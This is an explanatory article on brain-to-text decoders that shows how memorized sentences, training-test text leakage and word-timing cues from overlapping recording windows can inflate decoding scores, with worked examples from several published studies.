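# Neural decoders that memorize outputs or read timing cues, and how evaluations miss it

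## What a brain-to-text decoder does and how it is scored

A brain-to-text decoder is a program that turns recordings of brain activity into words. Researchers build these decoders mainly to help people who have lost their speech communicate, and score them by how often they produce the right words. But a good score can be misleading, because a decoder may not need brain activity to get it. In *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text*, Jayalath and Parker Jones (2026) trained a widely copied decoder on recordings from a person listening to speech, and it scored 22.3% at picking the right word out of fifty. When they trained the same decoder on artificial signals with no brain activity, it scored 22.0%. The artificial signals kept only the timing of the words from the experiment, which was enough to produce almost the whole score.

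### Recording the brain

Four methods supply most of the data. Electrodes implanted on the brain's surface or in its tissue record the electrical activity of nearby cells. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) uses a few hundred sensors around the head to measure the magnetic fields that neural currents produce. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages on the scalp. *A Survey on Bridging EEG Signals and Generative AI* (Shukla, Torres and colleagues, 2025) notes that EEG follows changes within milliseconds but locates them poorly. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen, which lag behind the neural activity and blur together the responses to several seconds of words.

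Decoders that use brain implants are more accurate than non-invasive ones. The survey *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (Yang, Duan et al., 2026) lists an implanted system that turned a participant's attempted speech into text with 97.5% of the words correct, from a vocabulary of 125,000. Meta's *From Brain Waves to Words* (2026) reports that the company's Brain2Qwerty v2, which decodes typing from MEG, gets 61% of words right, compared with 8% for other non-invasive methods.

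Every method is short of data. Implants need neurosurgery, and each of six clinical text decoders that Yang and colleagues compare had a single participant. Outside the clinic, the limit is how many hours a volunteer will spend being recorded. Meta recorded nine people for ten hours each and got about 22,000 typed sentences. Inner speech data is even harder to collect, because nobody can produce a true transcript of someone's spontaneous inner monologue. *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (Jain, 2026) therefore used silent reading as a stand-in and recorded one reader for about 49 hours. Both Meta and Jain found that accuracy rose with the logarithm of the amount of data, and Jain saw no sign of a plateau, so the shortage lowers accuracy.

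*Decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings across 723 participants* (d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues, 2024) pools nine datasets with nearly five million words in total. But the people in one study usually hear or read the same text. In the pooled dataset with the most participants, 295 people read a total of 706,000 words, all from only about 300 different sentences. The decoder has some 200 million adjustable parameters, so 300 sentences is not much for it to memorize.

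### From recording to words

The decoder of d'Ascoli and colleagues produced the 22.3%, and many later systems build on it. In a typical recording, a volunteer listens to *The Little Prince* in an MEG machine with 306 sensors. Software filters the recording, reduces it to 50 measurements a second and cuts out a three-second piece, called a word-aligned window, beginning at the known start of each word. Each window holds 150 time points for each of 306 sensors, or 45,900 numbers. The experimenters know where each word starts because they have the audio and its transcript, neither of which they would have for a patient trying to say something.

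Next, a convolutional network, which detects short patterns across sensors and time, compresses each window into a single vector (a list of numbers). A transformer then takes the vectors for all the words in a sentence and revises each one based on the others. It outputs a vector of 1,024 numbers for each word.

To get from a vector to a word, the decoder needs something to compare it with. Every word in the vocabulary has a vector of its own, an embedding, which the researchers take from an existing language model; words with related meanings tend to have similar embeddings. During training, the network's output for a window moves towards the embedding of the word that the volunteer heard and away from the embeddings of other words. At test time the decoder measures the angle between its output $\hat{z}$ and the embedding $e_w$ of every word $w$ on the list $V$, and picks the closest:

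$$\hat{w} = \arg\max_{w \in V} \cos(\hat{z}, e_w)$$

An optional last step brings in a language model, a program that assigns probabilities to sequences of words. Jayalath and Parker Jones gave each candidate sentence a score with two parts:

$$\text{score}(w_1, \dots, w_n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} A_i(w_i) + \lambda \log p_{\text{LM}}(w_1, \dots, w_n)$$

Here $A_i(w_i)$ is how strongly the recordings support word $w_i$ in position $i$, $p_{\text{LM}}$ is the probability the language model assigns to the sentence, and $\lambda$ sets the language model's weight. The decoder then searches for the sentence with the highest total.

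Many implanted systems instead predict phonemes, the individual sounds of speech, which a language model then assembles into words. Some non-invasive systems pass the encoded recording to a text generator, which writes the sentence word by word. Because a text generator can produce fluent English from almost any input, its output is hard to judge just by reading it.

A decoder's error rate depends partly on the list $V$. With a closed vocabulary, $V$ is a short, fixed list of words, often 50. An open-vocabulary decoder has no such short list, though in practice "open" often means a very large dictionary. Yang and colleagues report both conditions for one participant with implants, whose decoder made errors on 9.1% of words with a 50-word vocabulary and 23.8% with a 125,000-word vocabulary. Some experiments restrict the output further to a closed sentence set, a fixed list of whole sentences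 used for both training and testing.

### The scores

The network learns from training data, which are recordings paired with their correct words. Test data are recordings that the researchers hold back until the end. D'Ascoli and colleagues used about 80% of their data for training, 10% for choosing settings and 10% for testing. They assigned all recordings of the same sentence to the same set, even when different people had heard it.

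A decoder's score should be compared with chance, the score that guessing would give. Top-1 accuracy counts only the decoder's best candidate, so chance with 50 words is 2%. Researchers often use the more lenient top-10 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right word is among the ten best candidates. This reduces the penalty for ranking a near-synonym first, but it raises chance to 20% with 50 words and 4% with 250. *Temporal shortcuts confound non-invasive auditory language decoding and motivate shortcut-free evaluation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) confirmed these levels by filling every window with one constant number, after which two decoders averaged 21.6% and 4.4%. With 50 words, a score of 22% is therefore eleven times chance for top-1 accuracy but barely above chance for top-10. With few test trials, a decoder can also score somewhat above chance by luck, so researchers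 shuffle the labels many times to see how high the score can get by luck alone.

Common words also distort accuracy scores. The ten most frequent words typically make up about a quarter of a text, so a decoder that answers "the" every time will often be right. Researchers correct for this with balanced accuracy, which they compute by measuring accuracy for each word separately and then averaging over words. On a 50-word list, a decoder that always answers "the" scores 100% on that word and 0% on the other 49, so its balanced accuracy is 2%. The 22.3% and 22.0% figures are balanced top-1 accuracies.

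For whole sentences the usual measure is the word error rate (WER). It counts the fewest changes that separate the output from the correct sentence, where $S$ is the number of substituted words, $D$ the number missing, $I$ the number added and $N$ the length of the correct sentence:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Suppose the correct sentence is "please bring me some water" and the decoder produces "bring me the cold water". "Please" is missing, "the" replaces "some", and "cold" is extra. Three errors divided by the five words in the correct sentence gives a WER of 60%. Because extra words count as errors, a decoder that adds many of them can have a WER above 100%. Yang and colleagues cite one at 192.5%. The phoneme error rate (PER) is the same calculation applied to speech sounds.

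BLEU comes from machine translation and measures how much the output overlaps with the correct sentence. Its simplest version, BLEU-1, is roughly the share of words in the output that also occur in the correct sentence, with a penalty for outputs that are too short. Word order doesn't affect the score, so "the man bit the dog" gets a perfect BLEU-1 against "the dog bit the man", even though its WER is 40%. The two measures can also diverge widely in real systems. Yang and colleagues describe an EEG decoder that reached a BLEU-1 of 21.9, up from 13.7 for its baseline, while its WER was 110%.

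### Shortcuts, overfitting and prior knowledge

A shortcut is a rule that earns a high test score without the ability the test is meant to measure. The term comes from Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), whose *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* describes shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In all the training pictures, the stars were at the top right or bottom left and the moons were at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes switched positions, because it had learned to use location and ignore shape.

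An overfitted network has learned peculiarities of its training examples and does badly on new examples of the same kind, so an ordinary test set reveals overfitting. It doesn't reveal a shortcut, because the new examples have the same peculiarity as the old ones. Memorization can be either overfitting or a shortcut, depending on the test. A network that has memorized its training sentences will normally fail, but if the test consists of the same sentences in new recordings, the memorized sentences are scored as correct.

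Prior knowledge is harder to separate from shortcuts, since a useful decoder should treat "glass of water" as more likely than "glass of walker". Jayalath and Parker Jones tried the two-part score above on 100 short sentences that a patient might need, with a 92-word vocabulary, five recordings of each word, and a simpler decoder that handles each word separately. The decoder alone had a WER of 74.3%. The language model alone, with no brain input, had a WER of 73.8%, which is called the language-only baseline. Together they reached 36.6%. The language model would also be available in real use, and reporting its score separately keeps its contribution from being mistaken for brain decoding.

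Whether decoders should be given timing is more contested. Zhang and colleagues grant that the durations of words and sentences are useful information, and they count them as shortcuts mainly because current detectors cannot reliably find where words and sentences begin in the brain signal. Jayalath and Parker Jones are more willing to supply the start of each word, since a patient could attempt words one at a time and a separate program could detect each attempt. That is a fair point about devices, but if a decoder does as well on artificial signals as on real recordings, its score is not evidence that it uses the recordings, however easily a future device might get the timing.

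### From a score to a claim about the brain

When researchers present a decoding score as evidence that a program reads language from the brain, they rely on an argument that they seldom write out in full:

1. The score beats chance.
2. The test answers were not available in training.
3. Nothing in the input except brain activity carries information about the answer.
4. Neither the language model nor the scoring method supplies the answer.

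Therefore the decoder reads language from the brain.

Each shortcut breaks premise 2, 3 or 4. A memorized sentence breaks premise 2 if its text was in the training data, and relying on word timing breaks premise 3. Premise 4 fails when a text generator writes likely sentences regardless of the recording, or when the test uses teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct previous words as it predicts the next one. Checking premise 1 reveals none of these failures, and the artificial signals beat chance by as wide a margin as the real ones.

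Premise 3 covers more than timing. Muscle activity and eye movements leave traces in EEG. When a participant speaks or hears speech, the vibration can also reach the recording equipment and add a faint copy of the sound to the recorded signal. Yang and colleagues examined 22 reports for this sound contamination, and ten mention checking for it.

The conclusion can still be true if one of the premises is false. A decoder with access to word timing may still use some information from the brain, and finding out how much requires another experiment. Four true premises would also leave open what "language" means here. When someone reads a word on a screen, their brain responds to the shape of the letters as well as to the word, and a decoder could work from the shape alone. Jain changed the typography at random on every trial to weaken the link between a word and its shape, and describes the result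 as a partial separation.

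## Choosing from memorized sentences

That argument's second premise, that the test answers were not available in training, is false when researchers train and test a decoder on the same short list of sentences. The decoder can then get every word right without recognizing any individual word, because it only has to identify which sentence on the list the person is saying.

Output retrieval means producing a whole sentence stored from training instead of building it word by word from the signal. If $x$ is the recording and $s_1, \dots, s_K$ are the stored sentences, a decoder that retrieves computes

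$$f(x) = s_{k(x)}, \qquad k(x) \in \{1, \dots, K\}$$

so the recording affects the output only through one number, the sentence's position on the list. A decoder that composes takes each word from its own stretch of the recording:

$$f(x) = \big(w(x_1), w(x_2), \dots, w(x_n)\big)$$

In real composing decoders, neighbouring words and a language model also influence the choice of each word, but the words can still vary separately. Suppose the training sentences are "the man fed the bird" and "the dog chased the cat", and someone says "the man chased the cat". A composing decoder can get this right, but a retrieving decoder can only output one of its two stored sentences, however clear the recording is.

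A decoder that retrieves memorized sentences may well still use brain activity to choose the number $k$. It can also get $k$ from the length of the sentence, or from the first few words if the test reveals them. In all of these cases, a low word error rate is no evidence that the decoder recognizes words.

### How little a short list demands

Picking one of 50 equally likely sentences takes $\log_2 50 \approx 5.6$ bits, or between five and six well-chosen yes-or-no questions. Picking six words independently, each from 50 equally likely words, takes six times as much, about 34 bits, because there are $50^6$, or roughly 15.6 billion, possible sequences. Most of those sequences are nonsense, so a decoder built with some knowledge of English needs fewer than 34 bits, but grammar rules out far fewer sequences than a list of 50 sentences does.

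The word error rate hides this difference. Take a classifier that picks the right sentence 97% of the time and has no notion of words at all. The 97 correct sentences in every hundred have a WER of zero. Each of the three wrong ones shares few or no words with the sentence the person said, so its WER is around 100%. The average is

$$0.97 \times 0\% + 0.03 \times 100\% = 3\%$$

This classifier's WER of 3% comes from getting one whole sentence wrong in every 33. Readers who see that figure will usually picture a decoder that gets one word wrong in every 33, which would give the same average.

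### Fifty sentences and a 3% error rate

Makin, Moses and Chang (2020), in *Machine translation of cortical activity to text with an encoder–decoder framework*, reported such a figure. Their participants were four women who had electrodes on the surface of the brain so that doctors could locate the source of their epileptic seizures. The women read a set of sentences aloud several times, either 50 sentences with about 250 different words or 30 picture descriptions with about 125. The researchers trained a decoder on some of the readings and tested it on another, so every test item was a held-out repeat, meaning a new recording of a sentence already in the training data. No participant supplied more than 40 minutes of training data.

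The decoder has two main parts. An encoder network compresses the whole recording into a single vector. A second network generates the sentence from that vector one word at a time, using each word to help predict the next. For one participant reading the 50 sentences, the mean WER was about 3%. Makin and colleagues put the previous best for decoding speech at 60%, with a 100-word vocabulary.

With this design, the decoder could be retrieving memorized sentences. The single vector can act as a label for the sentence, and the second network can simply have learned which words go with which label. The sentences make the problem worse because many words must occur in only one of them. They average nine words, so the set contains about 450 words, of which some 250 are different. When the decoder gets a word that occurs in only one sentence right, the score doesn't distinguish recognizing the word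 from recognizing the sentence.

Makin and colleagues tested for this problem in several ways. They compared their decoder with an explicit sentence classifier, which holds a separate model of the speech sounds in each of the 50 sentences and picks the sentence whose model best fits the recording. The classifier's WER was about 33%, compared with about 3% for their decoder. Their decoder was much better than this classifier, but a better classifier could also have reached 3%. As a noise control, they replaced the recordings with random numbers, kept the original lengths, and retrained the decoder. The WER rose to about 100%, so the decoder was not relying on sentence length alone, but it could still have been using brain activity to choose among whole sentences.

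Makin and colleagues concluded, mainly from another experiment, that the decoder "is not merely classifying sentences" and must have learned something about words. One participant had read the 50 test sentences only twice, apart from the test pass, and her WER was about 53%. When they added her recordings of 410 other sentences to the training data, her WER on the original 50 fell by 31%. A second participant's data showed a similar pattern when limited to two passes, but a third participant's results did not improve.

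The conclusion is reasonable but stronger than the experiment supports. More speech from the same person also helps the encoder learn what useful brain activity looks like at each electrode, which would improve a sentence classifier too. Makin and colleagues mention learning such lower-level features as a possible benefit of the extra data. Another of their results is consistent with this explanation. Training the network first on a different participant reading the same 50 sentences lowered the WER by about 17%, although this added no new words or sentences. The direct test would have been to leave some sentences out of training and see whether the decoder could produce them, but every test sentence in the study had also occurred in training.

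The decoder's mistakes are stronger evidence that it chooses from memorized sentences. A decoder that composed its own would be expected to get mostly isolated words wrong, but when a participant read "a roll of wire lay near the wall", this one produced "will robin wear a yellow lily". For "those thieves stole thirty jewels" it gave "which theatre shows mother goose", and for "she wore warm fleecy woolen overalls" it gave "the oasis was a mirage". Makin and colleagues note that the errors often contain pieces of other training sentences, or all of one. They suggest that this bias towards legitimate sentences probably improves the score, which it would on a closed sentence set.

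Some errors also show that brain activity influenced the choice. "Robin wear" sounds like "roll of wire", and "theatre" begins like "thieves". A strict lookup table could not have produced "did turner is a pop singer", the output for a sentence about Tina Turner. Most likely, the recording supplied some information about sounds, and the decoder used it mainly to choose a sentence it had memorized.

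### Fifty words instead

The same laboratory soon ran an experiment that largely prevents retrieval. In *Neuroprosthesis for Decoding Speech in a Paralyzed Person with Anarthria*, Moses, Metzger and colleagues (2021) worked with a 36-year-old man who had been unable to articulate speech since a stroke at 20. They placed 128 electrodes over the part of his brain that controls speech. Over 81 weeks, they recorded 9,800 attempts to say single words from a list of 50.

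The system that they built from these recordings has separate parts:

1. A detector watches the brain activity and marks the moment when he starts trying to say a word.
2. A classifier takes the four seconds around that moment and gives each of the 50 words a probability.
3. A search combines these probabilities with those of a language model, much like the two-part score described earlier, and picks the most likely sentence.

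The test used a fixed list of 50 sentences made from the same 50 words, but Moses and colleagues trained the detector and the classifier only on words the participant attempted one at a time, so neither could have memorized a sentence. Only the language model could favour whole sentences, and they had trained it on sentences collected from the public.

The median word error rate (WER) was 60.5% without the language model and 25.6% with it. Sentences that the language model generated at random had a WER of 92.1%. The full system decoded 80 of the 150 attempted sentences without error.

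The decoder with a WER of 25.6% had a harder task than the one with 3%, because it had to identify every word. Its classifier got single words right 47.1% of the time, against a chance level of 2%. If it did equally well on each word of a six-word sentence, with independent errors and no help from a language model, it would get the whole sentence right only $0.471^6 \approx 1\%$ of the time. A retrieving decoder makes one choice per sentence, so its errors don't accumulate like this. The two studies also differ in that Makin's participants were speaking aloud and Moses's could not speak, and it isn't possible to say how much of the gap each difference explains.

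### How test sentences leak into training

In a closed sentence set the overlap between training and test is at least deliberate. In larger datasets it can go unnoticed. Text leakage is the presence of a test sentence's text in the training data, even if the test recording is new. It often comes from a step that looks like good practice, which is to test on people the decoder has never encountered. Suppose that twelve people read the same set of sentences while wearing EEG caps:

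1. The researchers use ten people for training, one for choosing settings and one for the final test.
2. No recording of the test person's brain occurs in the training data, so the test looks strict.
3. But the other ten people read the same sentences, so the text of every test sentence occurs in training ten times, each time with a different recording.
4. The decoder contains a text generator that trains by teacher forcing. The ten recordings of a sentence all differ and its words never do, so the correct previous words are a much more reliable guide to the next word than the brain signal is.
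5. At test time, a few words are enough to set off the rest of a sentence that the generator has memorized.

Yin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Subject Data Splitting for Brain-to-Text Decoding*, examined five ways earlier work had split brain-to-text data and found that four leak text. They then retrained two published decoders, UniCoRN and EEG2Text, and scored each on an additional test set that shared neither text nor people with the training data. As a control, they also scrambled the brain recordings going into the decoder.

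The table gives UniCoRN's BLEU-1 scores on ZuCo, a collection of EEG recordings from twelve people reading English.

| How the researchers divided the data | Ordinary test set | Same test set, shuffled recordings | Additional test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| By participant, with text in common | 58.1 | 59.2 | 18.5 |
| No participants or text in common | 23.3 | 19.4 | 22.9 |

With leaked text, the decoder did slightly better on scrambled recordings than on real ones, so its BLEU-1 score of 58.1 is not evidence of brain decoding. On new text the score fell to 18.5, and even that overstates the decoder's performance, because BLEU-1 ignores word order. BLEU-2, which counts pairs of neighbouring words, fell from 49.2 to 1.3. EEG2Text showed a similar pattern, with BLEU-1 scores of 51.2 on the leaked test, 50.6 with shuffled recordings and 17.4 on new text.

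Unlike Makin's decoder, which seems to have used brain activity to choose a stored sentence, this decoder produced stored text regardless of the recording.

Yin and colleagues used an fMRI dataset of people listening to stories to separate the effect of overlap in participants from that of overlap in text. When they split the data by participant, testing on new people who heard the same stories as in training, UniCoRN's BLEU-1 was 49.6. It fell to 26.4 when they split by story and tested the same people on new text, and to 22.8 when both the people and the text were new. Nearly all of the inflation therefore came from overlap in text.

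Leakage can also lead researchers to train a decoder for too long. They usually decide when to stop by watching the score on a validation set, and if that set shares sentences with the training set, the score keeps rising as the decoder memorizes more. This may be why the decoder trained on leaky data did worse on new text (18.5) than the one trained on clean data (22.9). Even the clean decoder used little information from the brain, since scrambling the recordings lowered its score by only about four points. Researchers can prevent leakage by keeping every copy of a sentence on one side of the split, as d'Ascoli and colleagues did with their nine datasets.

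### Unrelated sentences in NeuSpeech

A harder case is a decoder that passes a noise control but still fails on new sentences. In *NeuSpeech*, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2024) adapted the speech recognition model Whisper to take MEG recordings instead of sound. They used two datasets, one of people listening to English stories (661 different sentences) and one of people listening to Dutch (360). They split both by recording and used 80% for training. Each Dutch sentence occurs in about 30 recordings on average, so if the split was random, the chance that a typical test sentence did not also appear in the training data is about $0.2^{29}$, effectively zero.

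NeuSpeech reached a BLEU-1 of 60.3 on the English data and 52.9 on the Dutch without teacher forcing, a better test than earlier decoders had faced. When Yang and colleagues fed it random noise, it scored zero, so its output does depend on the recording. They then split the English data in other ways. When they held out a whole recording session, in which people heard the same stories again, BLEU-1 was 53.2. It was 6.9 when they held out one story and 6.5 when they held out a random tenth of the sentences. For those last two tests, they also changed how the model selects words, which may account for a small part of the fall.

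The published samples of Dutch output include some long sentences that are correct word for word and others that begin correctly but are wrong after that. The most interesting ones are fluent but unrelated to what the person heard. In one case, the correct sentence was about a firm celebrating its tenth anniversary with a huge party, and the output was "De magere dronkelap die de uitsmijter ontloopt heeft iets te verbergen" (the scrawny drunk who is dodging the bouncer has something to hide). In another, the person heard a sentence about a reporter interviewing a tired ballerina, and the output described pupils walking to school while cheerfully playing their purple drums.

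These outputs may be training sentences that the decoder retrieved by mistake, like the yellow lily in Makin's experiment. Their form gives this some support. The sentences written for the Dutch dataset are 9 to 15 words long, and half have a relative clause. Both outputs have 11 words, and the one about the drunk has a relative clause. They are also oddly specific, as sentences written for experiments tend to be.

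Fluent but irrelevant output does not prove that a decoder is retrieving memorized sentences, because a text generator can also produce stock sentences of its own. When Yang and colleagues ran an older EEG decoder on the English data for comparison, it produced the same remark for several quite different recordings, about a man who had no idea how long it would take him to get home. To show that this was retrieval, one would have to find the remark in the training text.

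Three checks would show whether NeuSpeech is choosing from memorized sentences. The simplest is to search for each wrong output in the list of 360 sentences published with the recordings. An exact match for the output about the drunk and the bouncer would almost rule out coincidence. For outputs that match only in part, one could count the word changes needed to turn each output into its nearest training sentence, then compare that count with the count for the nearest sentence in a list of similar sentences that the model never trained on. The most convincing check is to remove the sentence about the drunk from the training data, retrain the model, and see whether it ever produces that sentence again.

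NeuSpeech could still retrieve memorized sentences even though Yang and colleagues trained only the half of Whisper that processes the recording and left the half that writes the text unchanged. The trained half would only have to learn some 360 internal patterns, each of which leads the fixed half to write one particular sentence. The memorized sentences would then be stored in the part of the network that people usually credit with reading the brain.

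Yang and colleagues also tried to show that the model recognizes individual words. They trained it on short clips and tested it on single words, where it was right 5.8% of the time. They compared this with a chance level of 0.04% (one in 2,251) and concluded that the model had learned something. But that chance level assumes every word is equally common. "The" makes up around one word in twenty of ordinary English, so a decoder that always answers "the" could get close to 5.8%. Balanced accuracy would be a better test.

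The strongest evidence about NeuSpeech is still the drop in its score from 53.2 to 6.5. Most of the score depended on the test text having been in the training data, wherever the Dutch sentences came from.

### Whether a short list is good enough

Still, someone who cannot speak would gain a great deal from 50 sentences that work reliably, and would hardly care whether the device recognizes words or whole sentences. Makin and colleagues say, more modestly, that even a few hundred words would be very useful to such a patient.

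The reply is right if the claim is only that a device lets its user choose among 50 messages. A held-out repeat is the right test of that claim, since the user would keep saying the same 50 sentences in daily use, and a 3% error rate would be excellent. In their survey, Yang and colleagues call this candidate identification and separate it from exact transcription and from recovering the general meaning. Each of these tasks needs its own test, even though all three produce text.

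This result doesn't support the claim that the decoder recognizes words, or that it would work on a sentence outside the list. It also doesn't justify a comparison with human transcribers. Makin and colleagues correctly note that a WER of 5% is professional level for transcribing speech, but a professional has to transcribe sentences that weren't supplied in advance.

Retrieval also has practical drawbacks. To add a fifty-first sentence, the user has to record it several times and the researchers have to retrain the decoder, whereas a composing decoder could produce it immediately if its vocabulary already included the words. Retrieval errors are also harder to catch. A composing decoder's errors are often visibly garbled, so a listener knows to ask again, but a retrieving decoder produces a well-formed sentence even when it picks the wrong one. That could matter a lot if the list contains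 both "I am in pain" and "I am comfortable."

Evaluations should compare a device that selects sentences from a list with other ways of selecting from a list. The man in the study by Moses and colleagues could already type about five correct words a minute with small head movements, and someone with that much control could pick a phrase from a menu without brain surgery. A sentence selector is much easier to justify for people who have no such movement left.

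### From stored sentences to speech sounds

Makin and colleagues describe a trade-off in choosing a decoder's basic unit. Whole sentences are the easiest to tell apart, but any list of them covers very little of the language. A few dozen speech sounds cover all of English, but they are hard to distinguish because each is short and changes with its neighbours. Makin and colleagues had under 40 minutes of data per person and chose words. Later implanted decoders, which had far more data and electrodes that record from closer to individual cells, used speech sounds.

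In *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis*, Willett, Kunz and colleagues (2023) implanted four small electrode arrays in a participant whose speech had become unintelligible because of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. Every 80 milliseconds, their network estimated the probability of each phoneme. A language model with a 125,000-word vocabulary then found the most likely sentence. By the last day, the training data contained 10,850 sentences from recorded telephone conversations.

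The 23.8% WER in the previous section comes from test sentences that were not in the training set, so memorized sentences could not help this decoder. Before the language model was applied, the phoneme error rate was 19.7%, so the network got about four in five sounds right. This is much better evidence of reading speech from the brain than Makin's 3%, even though the WER is about eight times as high.

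Willett and colleagues also ran a single-word test without a language model. A simple classifier, using one second of neural activity, picked the right word out of 50 in 94% of attempts. Two of the four arrays were in a different region, traditionally known as part of Broca's area, and the same kind of classifier reached at most 12% accuracy with those. The timing of the trials was the same for both regions, so a classifier that relied on timing should have done well with either.

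The same decoder's lower WER of 9.1% comes from a test with the 50 words and the test sentences of Moses and colleagues. The phoneme error rate in that test was 21.4%, slightly worse than with the large vocabulary, so the network was no better at identifying phonemes from brain activity. The WER was lower because there were fewer words to choose between. When the researchers reprocessed the same recordings with larger and larger vocabularies, the advantage had mostly gone by about 1,000 words.

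A decoder that works with sounds can produce words for which it has no recordings. *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* (Card, Wairagkar and colleagues, 2024) describes a system of the same type, built for another participant with ALS. On the second day of use, after about two hours of training data in all, it got 90.2% of words right with a vocabulary of 125,000. A person can say only a small fraction of those words in two hours, so a decoder that needed recordings of every word could not have offered such a vocabulary. The system later reached the 97.5% mentioned earlier and, according to the review *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* (2026), held it for more than eight months.

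Two public competitions, Brain-to-Text '24 and '25, now use recordings from these two participants. Entrants receive the brain recordings for 1,200 and 1,450 test sentences, respectively, but the organisers withhold the correct text so that entrants can't adjust their decoders to it. Withholding the text doesn't prevent leakage if any of the test sentences also occur in the training data. In *A Cross-Species Neural Foundation Model for End-to-End Speech Decoding*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder on 367 hours of recordings from humans and monkeys, then taught it to identify phonemes. With a conventional language model and another model to merge the outputs of several copies, it reached a WER of 5.1% in the first competition and 1.8% in the second. Decoding of imagined speech is at an earlier stage, with far less data. Their decoders for it use a 50-word vocabulary, and the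 two participants supplied only 500 and 712 sentences.

They also built a version in which the encoder passes its output directly to a language model that writes the sentence, without producing a list of phonemes first. Its basic design is the same as Makin's, with one network that summarizes the recording and another that turns the summary into words, and it has at least as much capacity to memorize. Its error rates were 10.2% and 7.8%, higher than those of the version that produces phonemes first.

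## Word timing that gives away the word

If none of the test sentences occurs in the training data, a decoder can't score well by retrieving one, but it can still score well without using brain activity. The decoder that scored 22.3% on brain recordings and 22.0% on artificial signals was tested only on new sentences in both cases. It could score as well without brain activity because of how the researchers cut up the recording.

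### Encoding a whole sentence at once

d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues, in *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings*, the 2025 journal version of their preprint, compared two versions of their decoder. One encodes each word's three-second window separately and predicts the word from that window alone. The other adds the transformer, which receives the vectors for all the words in a sentence together. Adding it raised accuracy by 50% on average across nine datasets, so that a score of 20%, for example, would become 30%.

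The gain was plausible, because neighbouring words help predict each other and the brain is still responding to one word when the next arrives. D'Ascoli and colleagues had also prevented text leakage and trained the transformer from scratch, so it had not learned language patterns from other text.

Other researchers soon adopted the method. In *The 2026 PNPL Competition*, Mantegna, Elvers and colleagues (2026) made it the reference decoder for a contest in predicting words from MEG, where it picked the right word out of 50 in 25.6% of cases. They compared this with a chance level of 2%, which can't show whether the decoder used a timing cue. Jayalath and Parker Jones, who exposed the problem, were among the contest's organisers and had used the same kind of windows in their own decoder, MEG-XL.

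### How overlapping windows reveal duration

In the speech that Jayalath and Parker Jones studied, a new word starts about every 0.28 seconds, so a three-second window covers around ten words, and the windows for consecutive words overlap almost entirely. Suppose one word starts 10.0 seconds into the recording and the next starts at 10.3 seconds. A sharp peak in the sensor signal at 11.0 seconds then appears 1.0 second into the first window and 0.7 seconds into the second. The 0.3-second difference is the time between the starts of the two words.

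The same reasoning works for the whole overlap. Let $X$ be the recording and let word $i$ start at sample $t_i$, so that its window is $x_i[n] = X[t_i + n]$. If the next word starts $d$ samples later, then

$$x_{i+1}[n] = X[t_i + d + n] = x_i[n + d]$$

wherever the windows overlap. To recover $d$, one can slide one window along the other and find the shift $\ell$ at which they differ least:

$$E(\ell) = \sum_{c,\,n} \big| x_{i+1,c}[n] - x_{i,c}[n+\ell] \big|^2$$

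$E(\ell)$ is the squared difference at shift $\ell$, summed over sensors $c$ and overlapping samples $n$. The interval $d$ is the shift that minimizes $E$. In an unprocessed recording, $E$ is zero at the correct shift. Preprocessing subtracts a different baseline from each window, which moves a sensor's values up or down by a constant but doesn't change the signal's shape, so the match is still easy to find.

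The formula works for any signal that varies enough for one stretch to be recognizable. A traffic recording would work as well as a brain recording if someone cut it at the right moments.

The decoder can do this calculation implicitly. The vector for each window can encode the position of a distinctive feature within that window, and the transformer can compare those positions across windows. A network that encodes each window separately can't make this comparison.

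Jayalath and Parker Jones found that 99.9996% of neighbouring windows overlap and that they share 90.6% of their samples on average. Across 122,120 pairs of neighbouring words, the interval between the two word onsets had a correlation of 0.90 with the duration of the first word. The interval and the duration aren't quite the same because speakers pause.

### From a duration to a word

A duration helps to identify a word because some words are usually short and others usually long. Bayes' rule gives the probability of word $w$ after an interval $d$:

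$$P(w \mid d) = \frac{P(d \mid w)\,P(w)}{\sum_{v} P(d \mid v)\,P(v)}$$

Take a vocabulary of two words, "the" and "water", with invented figures. "The" is nine times as common, so the probability of "water" is 10% before any timing is known. Suppose that 10% of the intervals after the start of "the" are longer than 200 milliseconds, compared with 95% of those after the start of "water". If the interval is long, the probability of "water" becomes

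$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.1}{0.95 \times 0.1 + 0.10 \times 0.9} \approx 51\%$$

If the interval is short, the same calculation gives 0.6%. The length of the interval alone can change "water" from an unlikely candidate to the most likely one, or almost rule it out.

Many of the 50 words have similar durations, so timing only narrows the list. But a decoder that could narrow it to four or five equally likely candidates and then guessed would be right 20% to 25% of the time, compared with 2% for guessing at random from all 50.

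The transformer also has access to the intervals of the whole sentence, which are more informative than a single interval. Two short words followed by a long one could well be a preposition, an article and a noun, as in "in the garden". Balanced accuracy corrects for how common words are but not for how long they last, so it doesn't rule out this cue.

### The same score without a brain

To measure how much of the score could come from timing, Jayalath and Parker Jones used MEG recordings of one person listening to about 80 hours of audiobooks, podcasts and separate sentences. They trained versions of the decoder on five kinds of input and measured balanced top-1 accuracy with 50 words, where chance is 2%.

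| Input to the decoder | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| MEG, all windows of a sentence together | 22.3% |
| Synthetic signal with overlapping windows | 22.0% |
| Only the intervals between words | 22.9% |
| MEG, each window separately | 9.5% |
| Synthetic signals without overlap | 5.8% |

The synthetic signal had 306 channels, like the MEG, and consisted of smooth pulses at random moments. The researchers generated it without reference to the words, then cut it into windows at the true start of each word, so the windows within a sentence overlapped exactly as the MEG windows did. They generated new signals throughout training so the decoder couldn't memorize them. For the version without overlap, they generated a separate signal for every window.

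Encoding the windows together raised the MEG score by 12.8 points, but a decoder given only a list of time intervals did as well as one given recordings from 306 sensors. The 9.5% score from encoding the windows separately is a better estimate of how well this method identifies words from brain activity. That is less than half the headline figure but almost five times chance.

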